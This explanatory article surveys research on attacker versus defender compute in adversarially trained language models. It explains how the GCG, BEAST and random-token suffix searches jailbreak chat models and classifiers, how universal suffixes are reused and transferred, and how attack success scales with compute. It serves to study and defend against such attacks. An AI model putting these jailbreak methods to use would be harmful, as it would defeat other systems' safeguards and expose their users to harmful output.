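# Attacker compute versus defender compute in adversarially trained language models

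## What do attackers and defenders spend compute on, and how is it counted?

Adversarial training is a method for hardening a machine-learning model against hostile inputs. Developers attack their own model, pair each attacked input with the correct or safe answer, and train the model further on these pairs. Researchers first found the weakness in image classifiers, where a small change to a picture can change the label the model assigns. Language models have the same weakness. A few added words can get a spam email past a filter, and a chatbot that refuses a harmful request may comply when the right string of odd-looking text is added after it. Researchers call this kind of attack on a chatbot a jailbreak.

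The attacker spends compute running the model repeatedly to search for text that breaks it. The defender runs the same kind of search to find training material, then spends more compute on the training itself. A longer search can break a model that withstood a shorter one, so a verdict of "broken" or "safe" is of little use without knowing how much compute the search used. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the work factor, a computer security term for the effort an adversary must spend to get in. In its example, two models are asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt, yet a test that allows ten attempts scores both as equally unsafe.

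*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the first large public study to measure both attack and defense in compute. It examines how much extra compute adversarial training forces an attacker to spend, and whether that amount changes as models grow.

### Searching for an adversarial suffix

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, chosen to make the model fail, that the attacker adds to the end of a prompt. It usually looks like gibberish. In one of Howe and colleagues' examples, a model acts as a login system that compares two passwords. The system password is "spinodal", and the user has typed "distraught", followed by a suffix that begins "answers doing critics& economic!". The correct answer is still to deny access, but the attacker wants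 the model to grant it.

The Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^51 suffixes of ten tokens. An attacker cannot try them all, so an attack has to search a tiny part of that space effectively.

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. Against a chatbot, this loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Against a classifier, it measures how unlikely the model is to give the wrong label. The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats one iteration many times:

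1. Run the model forwards and backwards once. The backward run yields a gradient, which estimates, for each position in the suffix, how much the loss would change if any other token stood there.
2. Shortlist the most promising replacements at each position (Howe and colleagues take the top 256) and draw a batch of candidates from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in one token.
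3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The third step tests the candidates because the gradient gives only a linear estimate, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one token for another. This testing uses nearly all the computation. Success also depends a good deal on which swaps are tested. AutoPrompt, an older method, fixes one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of tests per iteration, Zou and colleagues got the chat model Vicuna-7B to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt.

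GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. It is no longer the strongest search of its type. *Claudini* (2026) used automated research to find better attack algorithms and compared methods under a budget of 10^17 operations each.

BEAST, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), builds the suffix from left to right without gradients. It keeps a small set of partial suffixes, called a beam. At each step it extends every suffix in the beam with several possible next tokens, scores the results, and keeps the best few. Howe and colleagues use a beam of 7 with 7 extensions each, so they score 49 candidates and keep 7 for each of 25 tokens. In the original version the possible next tokens come from the target model, which keeps the suffix closer to readable text but requires access to the model's token probabilities.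 A classifier does not generate text, so Howe and colleagues use a small separate language model for this step. Given one minute per prompt on a single graphics processor, BEAST broke Vicuna-7B on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 46% for the best rival method.

RandomToken is the baseline. It draws ten tokens at random and runs the model once. If the attack fails, it draws ten new tokens without using anything from earlier tries, so its success rate measures how well repeated random guessing works.

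### The defender's loop

Adversarial training uses such an attack during training. Howe and colleagues start with a model that already performs its task well on ordinary inputs. In each round, they attack a sample of training examples using the current model and add the results to a growing pool. They then train the model on a mixture of attacked examples from the pool and clean examples from the original data, and save a copy.

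The attack is repeated each round because training changes the model. A suffix that fooled it three rounds ago may do nothing now, and an attacker will search against the latest version. The clean examples help keep the model from getting worse at ordinary email as it learns to handle strange suffixes. The number of examples per round and how the attack grows stronger over time affect how robust the model becomes, but not how the loop's compute is counted.

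That cost has two parts, the search for attacked examples and the training on them, and defense compute includes both.

### The models and the tasks

Howe and colleagues use two families of models with openly available weights. One is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on how models change with size. They put consistency ahead of performance, training every Pythia model on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, whether the model had 70 million parameters or 12 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Howe and colleagues use ten Pythia sizes, starting at 14 million parameters.

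Qwen2.5 is the more capable and less transparent of the two families. The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes open models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data, some of it generated by larger Qwen models. The team has not released this data. Howe and colleagues attack Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters and adversarially train those of up to 7 billion. Both families are old by the standards of late 2026, but they are useful here because they come in many sizes.

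Most of the experiments turn these models into classifiers. The researchers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, then train the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The replacement removes some parameters, so the smallest Pythia classifier has 7.6 million and the largest has 11.6 billion.

| Task | What the model must do | Pythia, 7.6M / 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B / 14B |
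|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Tell spam email from legitimate email | 98.0% / 99.0% | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| IMDB | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 86.1% / 95.5% | 95.0% / 96.5% |
| Helpful | Pick the more helpful of two assistant conversations | 60.9% / 60.9% | 67.0% / 71.0% |
| Harmless | Pick the more harmless of two assistant conversations | 59.4% / 68.8% | 66.8% / 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Decide whether two passwords are identical | 99.5% / 99.5% | not run |
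| WordLength | Decide which of two words is longer | 87.6% / 96.0% | not run |
| StrongREJECT | Refuse harmful requests, as a chat model | not run | 55.6% / 98.1% |

The percentages are the lowest accuracies that Howe and colleagues recorded before any attack, and they largely explain the choice of classifiers. A model with 7.6 million parameters can sort email almost perfectly, so its failures under attack can be compared with those of a model 1,500 times larger. In the chat task, only the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of harmful requests before any attack, which leaves a narrow range of sizes in which to look for a trend. A classifier's answer is also plainly right or wrong, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's reply complies with a request takes judgment, for which Howe and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Classifiers are also of practical interest,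 since moderation and content filters are classifiers. The single chat task, StrongREJECT, provides only a little evidence on whether a trend among two-label classifiers holds for open-ended chat.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. Excluding inputs the model already got wrong matters most on hard tasks. For example, a classifier with 61% accuracy on 1,000 Helpful examples gets 390 wrong without an attack. Counting those errors as successes would give a 39% success rate before any attack took place. The rate is instead calculated over the 610 correct answers, so an attack that flips 305 of them has a 50% success rate. For the chat task, the rate is calculated only over requests the model refused before the attack.

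The definition also assumes that the suffix doesn't change the correct answer. This always holds in PasswordMatch and WordLength, because the model is instructed to ignore anything after the second item. For the other classification tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked inputs by hand.

### Counting floating-point operations

The common unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. The standard rules for counting FLOPs come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Here, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed.

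- A forward pass, in which the model reads the text and produces an output, costs about 2ND FLOPs.
- A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about 4ND.
- Training needs both, so it costs about 6ND.

The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the same rule, because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs.

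These approximations leave out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds a fraction of roughly n/12d to the total, where n is the text length in tokens and d is the width of the model's layers. On the 2,048-token passages used to pretrain Pythia, it adds about a third for the 70-million-parameter model but only 3% for the 12-billion one. Errors of this size hardly matter when the quantities being compared differ by factors of ten or more.

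To apply these rules to an attack, suppose a prompt and its suffix total 100 tokens and GCG tests 128 candidates per iteration, the number Howe and colleagues use. The candidates take 128 forward passes, or 256 × 100 × N FLOPs. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which adds 6 × 100 × N. One iteration therefore takes about 26,200N FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues count this same amount for the candidates and gradient in their GCG search, then add the compute for generating the chatbot's reply and judging it.

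The other attacks can also be measured in FLOPs. A RandomToken try is a single forward pass, which takes 200N FLOPs on the same input, so one GCG iteration uses as much compute as 131 random tries. Against models without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues run RandomToken for 1,280 tries, BEAST for 25 steps of 49 candidates, and GCG for ten iterations on the Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch tasks. These attacks use similar amounts of compute, about 256,000N, 245,000N and 262,000N FLOPs respectively, even though their numbers of tries, steps and iterations are very different.

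Under these rules, the defender spends most of the compute for adversarial training with GCG on searching for attacks. Training once on a 100-token example takes 600N FLOPs. A single GCG iteration on the same text takes 44 times as much, and finding one good attacked example takes several iterations.

FLOPs are one of several possible units. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, records model calls, elapsed time and FLOPs separately because mixing them hides which attacks are efficient under which circumstances. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also measure the attacker's budget in FLOPs because, unlike elapsed time, FLOPs do not depend on the hardware. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for counting calls to the target model when the attacker has no access to its weights,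 because every such attack must make those calls and access is often the scarce resource. This reasoning suits a hosted chatbot whose provider can cut off a suspicious account. It applies less to Howe and colleagues' main setting, where the attacker holds a copy of the model and can run it as often as the hardware allows.

### The share of pretraining compute

A raw FLOP count makes every large model look well defended, because each run of a large model takes more compute. Howe and colleagues therefore also divide attack and defense compute by the compute used for pretraining, the long initial phase in which the same model learned from general text.

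Pretraining a Pythia model with N parameters took 6 × N × 300 billion FLOPs, or 1.8 trillion × N. The illustrative GCG iteration took 26,200N FLOPs. N cancels in the division, so one iteration takes about 15 billionths of pretraining compute whatever the size of the model, and an attack of 128 iterations takes about two millionths. Howe and colleagues used this constant ratio to correct their data after a bug undercounted the FLOPs of some attacks on the 11.6-billion-parameter model. They rescaled the figures so that each iteration's share of pretraining compute matched that of the other model sizes.

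The cancellation depends on every Pythia model being trained on the same amount of text, which is unusual. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that to get the best model for a given compute budget, developers should double the training tokens whenever they double the model's size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often train small models on far more to get models that need less compute to run. The token count for each Qwen2.5 size is not public. Based on the previous Qwen generation, Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 10.5 trillion for each larger one.

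The next table covers several models under the same example attack, 128 GCG iterations on 100 tokens. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Attack cost in FLOPs | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 7.6M classifier | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10^13 | 1.9 millionths |
| Pythia, 11.6B classifier | 300 billion | 3.9 × 10^16 | 1.9 millionths |
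| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 18 trillion (estimate) | 1.7 × 10^15 | 0.03 millionths |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.5 trillion (estimate) | 2.3 × 10^16 | 0.05 millionths |
| Chinchilla, 70B | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^17 | 0.4 millionths |

As a share of the target model's pretraining compute, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is 35 times smaller than the attack on any Pythia model, because Qwen2.5 was trained on 35 times as much text. The difference doesn't reflect how well either model resists attack. Shares are useful for comparing model sizes within Pythia, but they are of very little use for judging which family is harder to break.

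In families where larger models are pretrained on more tokens, a fixed share of pretraining compute also lets the defender train on more examples as size grows, and the percentage alone doesn't show this. If the defender spends 0.001% of pretraining compute on training on attacked examples, not counting the search for attacks, any Pythia model can train on 3 million tokens, or 30,000 examples of 100 tokens. The same share covers 2,000 examples for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 140,000 for Chinchilla. So if models of every size needed the same number of examples to reach some level of robustness, the share required would stay flat across Pythia and shrink with size in a compute-optimal family. The attacker's compute is affected in the same way, since a fixed share allows 70 times as many iterations against Chinchilla as against the 1-billion-parameter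 model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which reanalyzes Howe and colleagues' public data, addresses this problem by stating which budget it compares defense compute with. If the compute needed for a defense grows as a power of the parameter count N, scaling helps the defender when that exponent is smaller than the budget's exponent. Pythia's pretraining budget grows in proportion to N. Under the compute-optimal rule, where tokens grow along with parameters, the budget grows as N squared, so the same measured defense compute looks much smaller relative to it.

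### Paid once, or paid per input

A defender runs adversarial training once per model, and every later user benefits. Howe and colleagues report attack compute per input. They divide the total for a test set by the number of inputs because they want to know how much compute an attacker needs to have a chance of breaking the model once.

The two figures can be plotted on one graph, but the attack figure covers a single search, so an attacker's total depends on how many searches they run. In the illustrative Pythia case, a defense that uses 0.001% of pretraining compute takes as much compute as about five attacks of 128 iterations each. Someone who needs one harmful answer runs one search, perhaps a few. A spammer who wants a separately tailored suffix for each of a thousand emails would use almost 200 times as much compute as the defender. Failed searches also add to the total. If searches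 of a given length work on 10% of inputs, the attacker runs about ten of them per success.

Attackers can also reuse one suffix across many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix over 25 harmful requests at once. On 100 requests not used in the search, it worked 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The search happens once, and each further use takes a single run of the model. Suffixes they optimized on open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they didn't have, though success varied widely. Someone who copies such a suffix from a website does no search, so a count of the attack's FLOPs would be essentially zero. Howe and colleagues instead run a new search for every input, which makes the attack on each input stronger but uses more compute per input than reusing a suffix.

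## How fast does attack success rise as the attacker spends more?

Attacks succeed on more inputs when they search longer. Howe and colleagues plotted attack success rate against attack compute, and on suitably scaled axes the points fall roughly on a straight line for all three attacks. A defender can therefore run a short search and estimate how often a longer one would succeed, as long as the trend continues.

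### A straight line in the log-odds

The horizontal axis is the logarithm of attack compute, and the vertical axis is the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a 50% success rate gives odds of 1 and a 2% rate gives odds of 2/98, or 1/49. The plot uses odds because they have no upper limit, whereas a straight line through the success rates themselves would eventually pass 100%.

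Write ρ for the success rate and κ for attack compute. A line with slope a and intercept b means that

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

Raising 10 to the power of each side removes the logarithms:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

The odds are therefore a power law in compute, and doubling κ multiplies them by 2^a. Solving for the success rate gives

ρ = 10^b κ^a / (1 + 10^b κ^a)

When success is rare, ρ ≈ 10^b κ^a, so the success rate rises as a power law in κ. When success is common, 1 − ρ ≈ 10^−b κ^−a, so the failure rate falls as a power law with an exponent of the same size. When a = 1, doubling compute raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, 50% to 67%, and 98% to 99%.

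The slope makes an enormous difference to the attacker's bill. The slopes in this table are illustrative.

| Rise in success rate | Odds multiply by | Extra compute at slope 1 | Extra compute at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 5.4 | 5.4-fold | 30-fold |
| 10% to 50% | 9 | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| 2% to 50% | 49 | 49-fold | about 2,400-fold |
| 50% to 98% | 49 | 49-fold | about 2,400-fold |

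Howe and colleagues mostly plot attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. For any one model, this divides κ by a constant, which shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. Under the formula, even a very small attack budget gives some chance of success, and the success rate has no ceiling below 100%.

### Larger models without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues first attacked classifiers trained only on their task. On WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, they ran GCG for two iterations instead of ten to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%. Success rates on these tasks are therefore not comparable with those on the other three, but they can be compared across model sizes within a task.

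Larger models are much more robust on IMDB, where GCG succeeds almost every time against the Pythia classifier with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against the largest one. On Spam, the trend reverses over part of the range, with the attack succeeding more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, increasing model size has no visible benefit.

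Better task performance doesn't explain this. Accuracy on clean inputs rises by about nine percentage points on IMDB and eight on WordLength from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, but only the IMDB classifiers become harder to attack.

The effect of model size is weaker in Qwen2.5 and equally uneven. Larger models are somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and any effect on Helpful is hard to see. Qwen2.5's sizes span a narrower range than Pythia's, which explains some of the difference, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the synthetic text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data also contributes. Robustness rises steadily with size only on the chat task, but the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already gone through safety training.

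Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, called the plot of vulnerability against size "a mess" in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the work. Even on Spam, where attack success in that version fell from around 90% to 10%, the improvement took a thousandfold increase in model size. These results give little support to the hope that robustness will come from scale alone, as many capabilities have.

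### Does the slope change with size?

Success after ten iterations is only one point on the line relating attack success to attacker compute. If that line rises slowly enough, a model that is easy to attack at low compute could still take a lot of compute to break reliably.

Attacks consistently need more iterations to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, but need similar numbers across Qwen2.5 sizes. In both families, attacking a larger model usually takes a larger share of its pretraining compute, though for Qwen2.5 part of this gap comes from differences in training data. According to the estimate Howe and colleagues use, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 1.7 times as many tokens as the others, so the same number of iterations is a smaller share of its pretraining compute.

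Howe and colleagues then fitted a slope for each model size and looked at how the slope changed. A falling slope helps the defender because each further doubling of compute gains the attacker less.

| Attack and family | Slope falls with size | Flat or unclear | Slope rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Pythia | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless | PasswordMatch, WordLength | |
| RandomToken, Pythia | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless, PasswordMatch | | WordLength |
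| BEAST, Pythia | Harmless | | Spam |
| GCG, Qwen2.5 | Spam | Harmless | |
| BEAST, Qwen2.5 | Harmless | | Spam |

The slope falls as models get larger in 12 of the 18 combinations. Among the exceptions, BEAST gains more from extra compute on larger Spam classifiers in both families. GCG shows the opposite on the same task, so the trend depends on the attack as well as the model. Most of the other exceptions involve PasswordMatch and WordLength. For GCG on Qwen2.5 and Harmless, the fitted slopes rise with size even though the larger models look harder to make progress against. Howe and colleagues warn that these fits can mislead.

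### The curve after a little adversarial training

After adversarial training, attack success still rises with attacker compute, but the attacker needs more compute to reach the same success rate. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained each model using 0.001% of its pretraining compute, then attacked it with up to 128 iterations of GCG. For Pythia models on the Spam task, a search using 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded against about 50% of inputs before adversarial training and fewer than 10% afterward.

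This drop takes the odds of success from 1 to less than 1/9. To get back to 50%, an attacker needs more than nine times as much compute if the new line has slope 1, and more than 81 times as much if it has slope 0.5.

After adversarial training, the attack success rate still rises smoothly with attacker compute, both for Pythia on Spam and for Qwen2.5 on Harmless. In both cases it rises more slowly against larger models, and this trend is clearer than it is for classifiers without adversarial training. The lowest success rates warrant some caution because the test sets hold 500 inputs, so a 1% rate means about five successful attacks.

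### Easy prompts, hard prompts and a smooth average

There is no obvious reason for the line to be so regular. An attack on any one input either succeeds or fails, and GCG might fail for fifty iterations and then succeed on the next. The best-developed explanation comes from work on simpler attacks, such as RandomToken, in which the attacker tries many independent random variations of a request and needs only one to work.

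Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured success on 159 harmful requests as the number of tries, N, rose to 10,000. They found that the curves approximately follow

−log(success rate) = a · N^−b

Here a and b are new constants, fitted for each model. If b = 0.3, ten times as many tries halves the left-hand side, so success rises from 50% to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied widely. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries on text to predict success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but their predictions were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates.

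When success is near 100%, −log(success rate) is almost equal to the failure rate, so under the formula the failure rate falls as a power of N. The same is true of the log-odds line at its upper end. Canale points out that such laws relate success to attack effort, not model size.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this result is odd. If one try on a given prompt succeeds with probability p, then all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which decays exponentially, much faster than any power law. In the data, they found this exponential decay on individual prompts and the power law only in the average over prompts.

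For example, in a made-up set of three prompts, a single try succeeds with probability 10% on the first, 1% on the second and 0.1% on the third.

| Tries | Easy prompt | Medium prompt | Hard prompt | Average success | Odds of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 99.996% | 63% | 88% | 7.2 |
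| 10,000 | ~100% | ~100% | 99.995% | 99.998% | about 66,000 |

Each prompt goes from mostly safe to almost certainly broken as the number of tries grows by a few factors of ten. Because the prompts break one after another, the average success rate rises steadily up to 1,000 tries, with the odds growing by a factor of four to nine per row. By 10,000 tries the hard prompt has been broken too, and the odds rise sharply because no harder prompt remains to hold the average down.

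Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law indefinitely only if the share of very hard prompts also falls as a power law as difficulty rises. For an exponent of 0.5, prompts with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per try must be a tenth as common as those with less than a 1-in-100 chance. Without this distribution the pattern breaks, as it did for Llama 3 8B in the data from Hughes and colleagues, where every prompt succeeded within the budget and the failure rate fell faster than a power law. The same mathematics fits Pythia models making repeated attempts at math problems, so the pattern is not limited to attacks.

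Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the single-try success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. The share of prompts on which every attack fails then falls as N^−α once the number of tries, N, is large. For example, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of prompts after 100 tries and α is 0.4, increasing the tries to 1,000 divides the remaining 40% by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, leaving 16%. Using 100 tries per prompt, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a baseline.

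When α = 1, their model gives an exact straight line for log-odds against log N. The probability of success after N tries is N/(N + β), so the odds are N/β and the slope is 1. When α is below 1, as Feng and colleagues often found, the slope starts higher and falls toward α, so a straight line approximates the curve only over a limited range.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained generator of adversarial suffixes on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An attack or defense that does better than another at one budget can therefore do worse at a different budget.

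### Power law or exponential?

How attack success approaches 100% matters a lot to a defender facing a persistent attacker. If the attacker's failure rate falls as N^−0.5, where N is the number of tries, cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many tries. If it falls exponentially, by 1% per try, 230 more tries are enough, regardless of how many the attacker has already made.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the attacker's failure rate can fall as a power law or exponentially. In their formula, the failure rate after k samples is approximately C · k^−ν · e^−μk. Without an adversarial suffix, some prompts are almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero and the failure rate follows the power law. A strong suffix, such as one found by GCG, gives even the safest prompt some fixed chance of an unsafe reply, so μ is positive and the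 exponential term eventually dominates. Under attack, the failure rate for Llama-3.2-3B departed from the power law, while the rate for GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to it.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both parts. A true power law should settle on one exponent, but in Biroli's tests on a Qwen2.5 chat model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli instead assumes that prompt difficulty, measured as the negative logarithm of the chance of success per try, follows a bell curve, which makes near-impossible prompts rarer than a power law requires. When fitted on 100 tries and extended to 10,000, Biroli's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta model of Feng and colleagues.

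Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the test set. Any finite list of prompts has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the curve depends only on that prompt, as in the last row of the three-prompt table. When Biroli used larger subsets of the 400 prompts, the bend moved to higher numbers of tries, as expected under this explanation. The bend also depends on the judge. It came at about 100 tries with a lenient automated judge, and the model's estimate was near 20,000 with a stricter one. Human reviewers agreed that replies flagged as harmful were harmful in only 14% of cases for the lenient judge, compared with 79% for the stricter one.

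The evidence so far favors Biroli. The contrast between Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-Turbo-4.5 fits the finite-list account just as well, since a weaker model runs out of hard prompts sooner. But Biroli varied the number of prompts using random perturbations, not the GCG suffixes that Halder and colleagues have in mind. Repeating the test with those suffixes on a much longer list of prompts would help settle the disagreement.

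### From random tries to GCG

These laws assume that each try is independent of earlier ones. That is true of RandomToken but not of GCG, where each iteration improves the suffix left by the last, and Biroli excludes GCG from the theory. Howe and colleagues fit their straight lines to data rather than deriving them from how the search works.

The success rate still averages over easy and hard inputs. Suppose each input has a breaking point, the amount of compute at which GCG first flips the model's answer. The success rate at a given budget is then the share of inputs whose breaking points lie below that budget. If the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the logarithms of the breaking points follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution.

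The slope measures how widely the breaking points are spread. At slope 1, the easiest tenth of inputs break with less than a ninth of the compute that the median input takes, and the hardest tenth need more than nine times as much. At slope 0.5, both factors become 81. Larger models have shallower slopes, so for the same median, some inputs are very hard to break and others take very little compute. Biroli finds the same trade-off for random tries. A shallow slope helps a defender whose attacker needs to break nearly every input, but it also helps a spammer, who only needs to break the easy ones.

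Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measured the compute used by four types of jailbreak, including optimization-based attacks, in FLOPs. They fitted a saturating exponential instead of a log-odds line. This curve climbs quickly and then levels off, possibly well short of complete success, whereas the log-odds line keeps rising toward 100%. The two can look much alike over the range of budgets that researchers can test, but they give very different forecasts for an attacker with a thousand times more compute.

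## How much adversarial training does a model need, and how does that change with size?

Adversarial training that uses 0.001% of pretraining compute makes a Pythia spam classifier much harder to attack, but some attacks still succeed. How much more compute a defender needs depends on the attack success rate they will accept, the model's size, and the training schedule. Howe and colleagues used different schedules for different model sizes, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

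### The training procedure

In each round of the loop described earlier, Howe and colleagues attack 200 training examples with GCG and add the results to the pool. They then train the model on 1,000 examples, some from this pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean examples. The total stays at 1,000 so that training takes the same compute in every round.

From the fifth round on, the pool holds more attacked examples than the 800 the model will train on, so the researchers sample from it. They rank the pool once by how recent each example is and once by the model's loss on it, which is high when the attack works. They average the two ranks, and an example's chance of selection halves with every 140 places further down. This favors attacks that are new or that still work against the model. By round 60 the pool holds 12,000 examples, and sampling evenly would use much of the training on attacks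 the model already resists.

The attack also gets stronger during training. In round r of R, GCG runs for 8 + 56r/R iterations, reaching 64 in the final round. Without this increase, the search would rarely find a successful attack in later rounds, because by then the model resists attacks of the original strength.

Howe and colleagues train larger models for fewer rounds, to spend similar amounts of compute at each size. A model with 1 billion parameters gets 8 rounds, and the number scales inversely with size, with a maximum of 60 and a minimum of 5. The four smallest Pythia models get 60 rounds, and those with more than about 1.6 billion parameters get 5.

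| Round | Attacked / clean examples | GCG iterations, 60-round schedule | GCG iterations, 5-round schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 / 800 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 400 / 600 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 600 / 400 | 11 | 42 |
| 4 | 800 / 200 | 12 | 53 |
| 5 | 800 / 200 | 13 | 64 |
| 30 | 800 / 200 | 36 | finished |
| 60 | 800 / 200 | 64 | finished |

The iteration counts come from the formula, rounded to whole numbers. Because the counts have a maximum and a minimum, total compute is roughly equal only for models between about 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The largest classifier has 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest and trains for a twelfth as many rounds, so its full schedule takes well over 100 times as much compute.

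For a model with N parameters and the 100-token input used earlier, attacking 200 examples takes about 42 million × N FLOPs at 8 iterations and 335 million × N at 64. Training on 1,000 examples takes 0.6 million × N. The full 60-round schedule uses about 0.6% as much compute as pretraining a Pythia model, and the 5-round schedule uses about 0.06%.

### Attack success falls and clean accuracy holds

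On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduce the attack success rate against these classifiers from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduce it to below 5% for models of every size.

Howe and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and every Pythia model trained against GCG kept or improved its starting accuracy. There is little sign here of the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy that some computer vision researchers have argued exists. The tradeoff may be easy to avoid on these tasks, since a classifier can safely ignore ten tokens of gibberish at the end of an email. A chat model could resist many attacks by learning to refuse any request containing odd text, but it would be less useful.

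### Fewer examples, more compute

Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training but more FLOPs to reach a given level of robustness, which makes them more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. They saw this for Pythia on Spam and IMDB and for Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless.

A larger model can need fewer rounds of adversarial training without needing less total compute, because each round takes more compute. For a fixed number of examples, the compute for attacking and training grows in proportion to the model's size. If a model ten times larger needed a tenth as many rounds, the total would stay the same. If it needed half as many, the total would be five times as high.

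Whether size helps the defender depends on whether compute is measured in absolute terms or relative to pretraining. If the adversarial training compute needed to reach a target scales as N^α, where N is model size, larger Pythia models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute when α is below 1, but they need less compute in absolute terms only when α is below 0. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute required but did not estimate α.

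### Estimating the exponent

Canale estimated how much adversarial training models of different sizes need, using data that Howe and colleagues released. The reanalysis, published in October 2026, was preregistered: Canale publicly filed the method, code and decision rule before examining any outcome. This makes it harder to look at the results first and then choose the target or set of models that gives the neatest trend.

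The data cover Pythia classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The largest is built from the openly released Pythia-2.8b.

 

For each training run, Canale added up the defense compute, including the search for attacks, until three conditions held:

1. A GCG attack of 128 iterations succeeded on at most 10% of inputs.
2. The success rate was still at or below 10% at the next saved model that Howe and colleagues had tested.
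3. Accuracy on clean inputs was within two percentage points of its starting value.

Howe and colleagues tested a saved model only every few rounds, so their data give a range for how much adversarial training each model needed. If a model was above the target at round 10 and below it at round 15, it reached the target between those rounds. Canale fitted a line on logarithmic axes with a method that uses these ranges directly.

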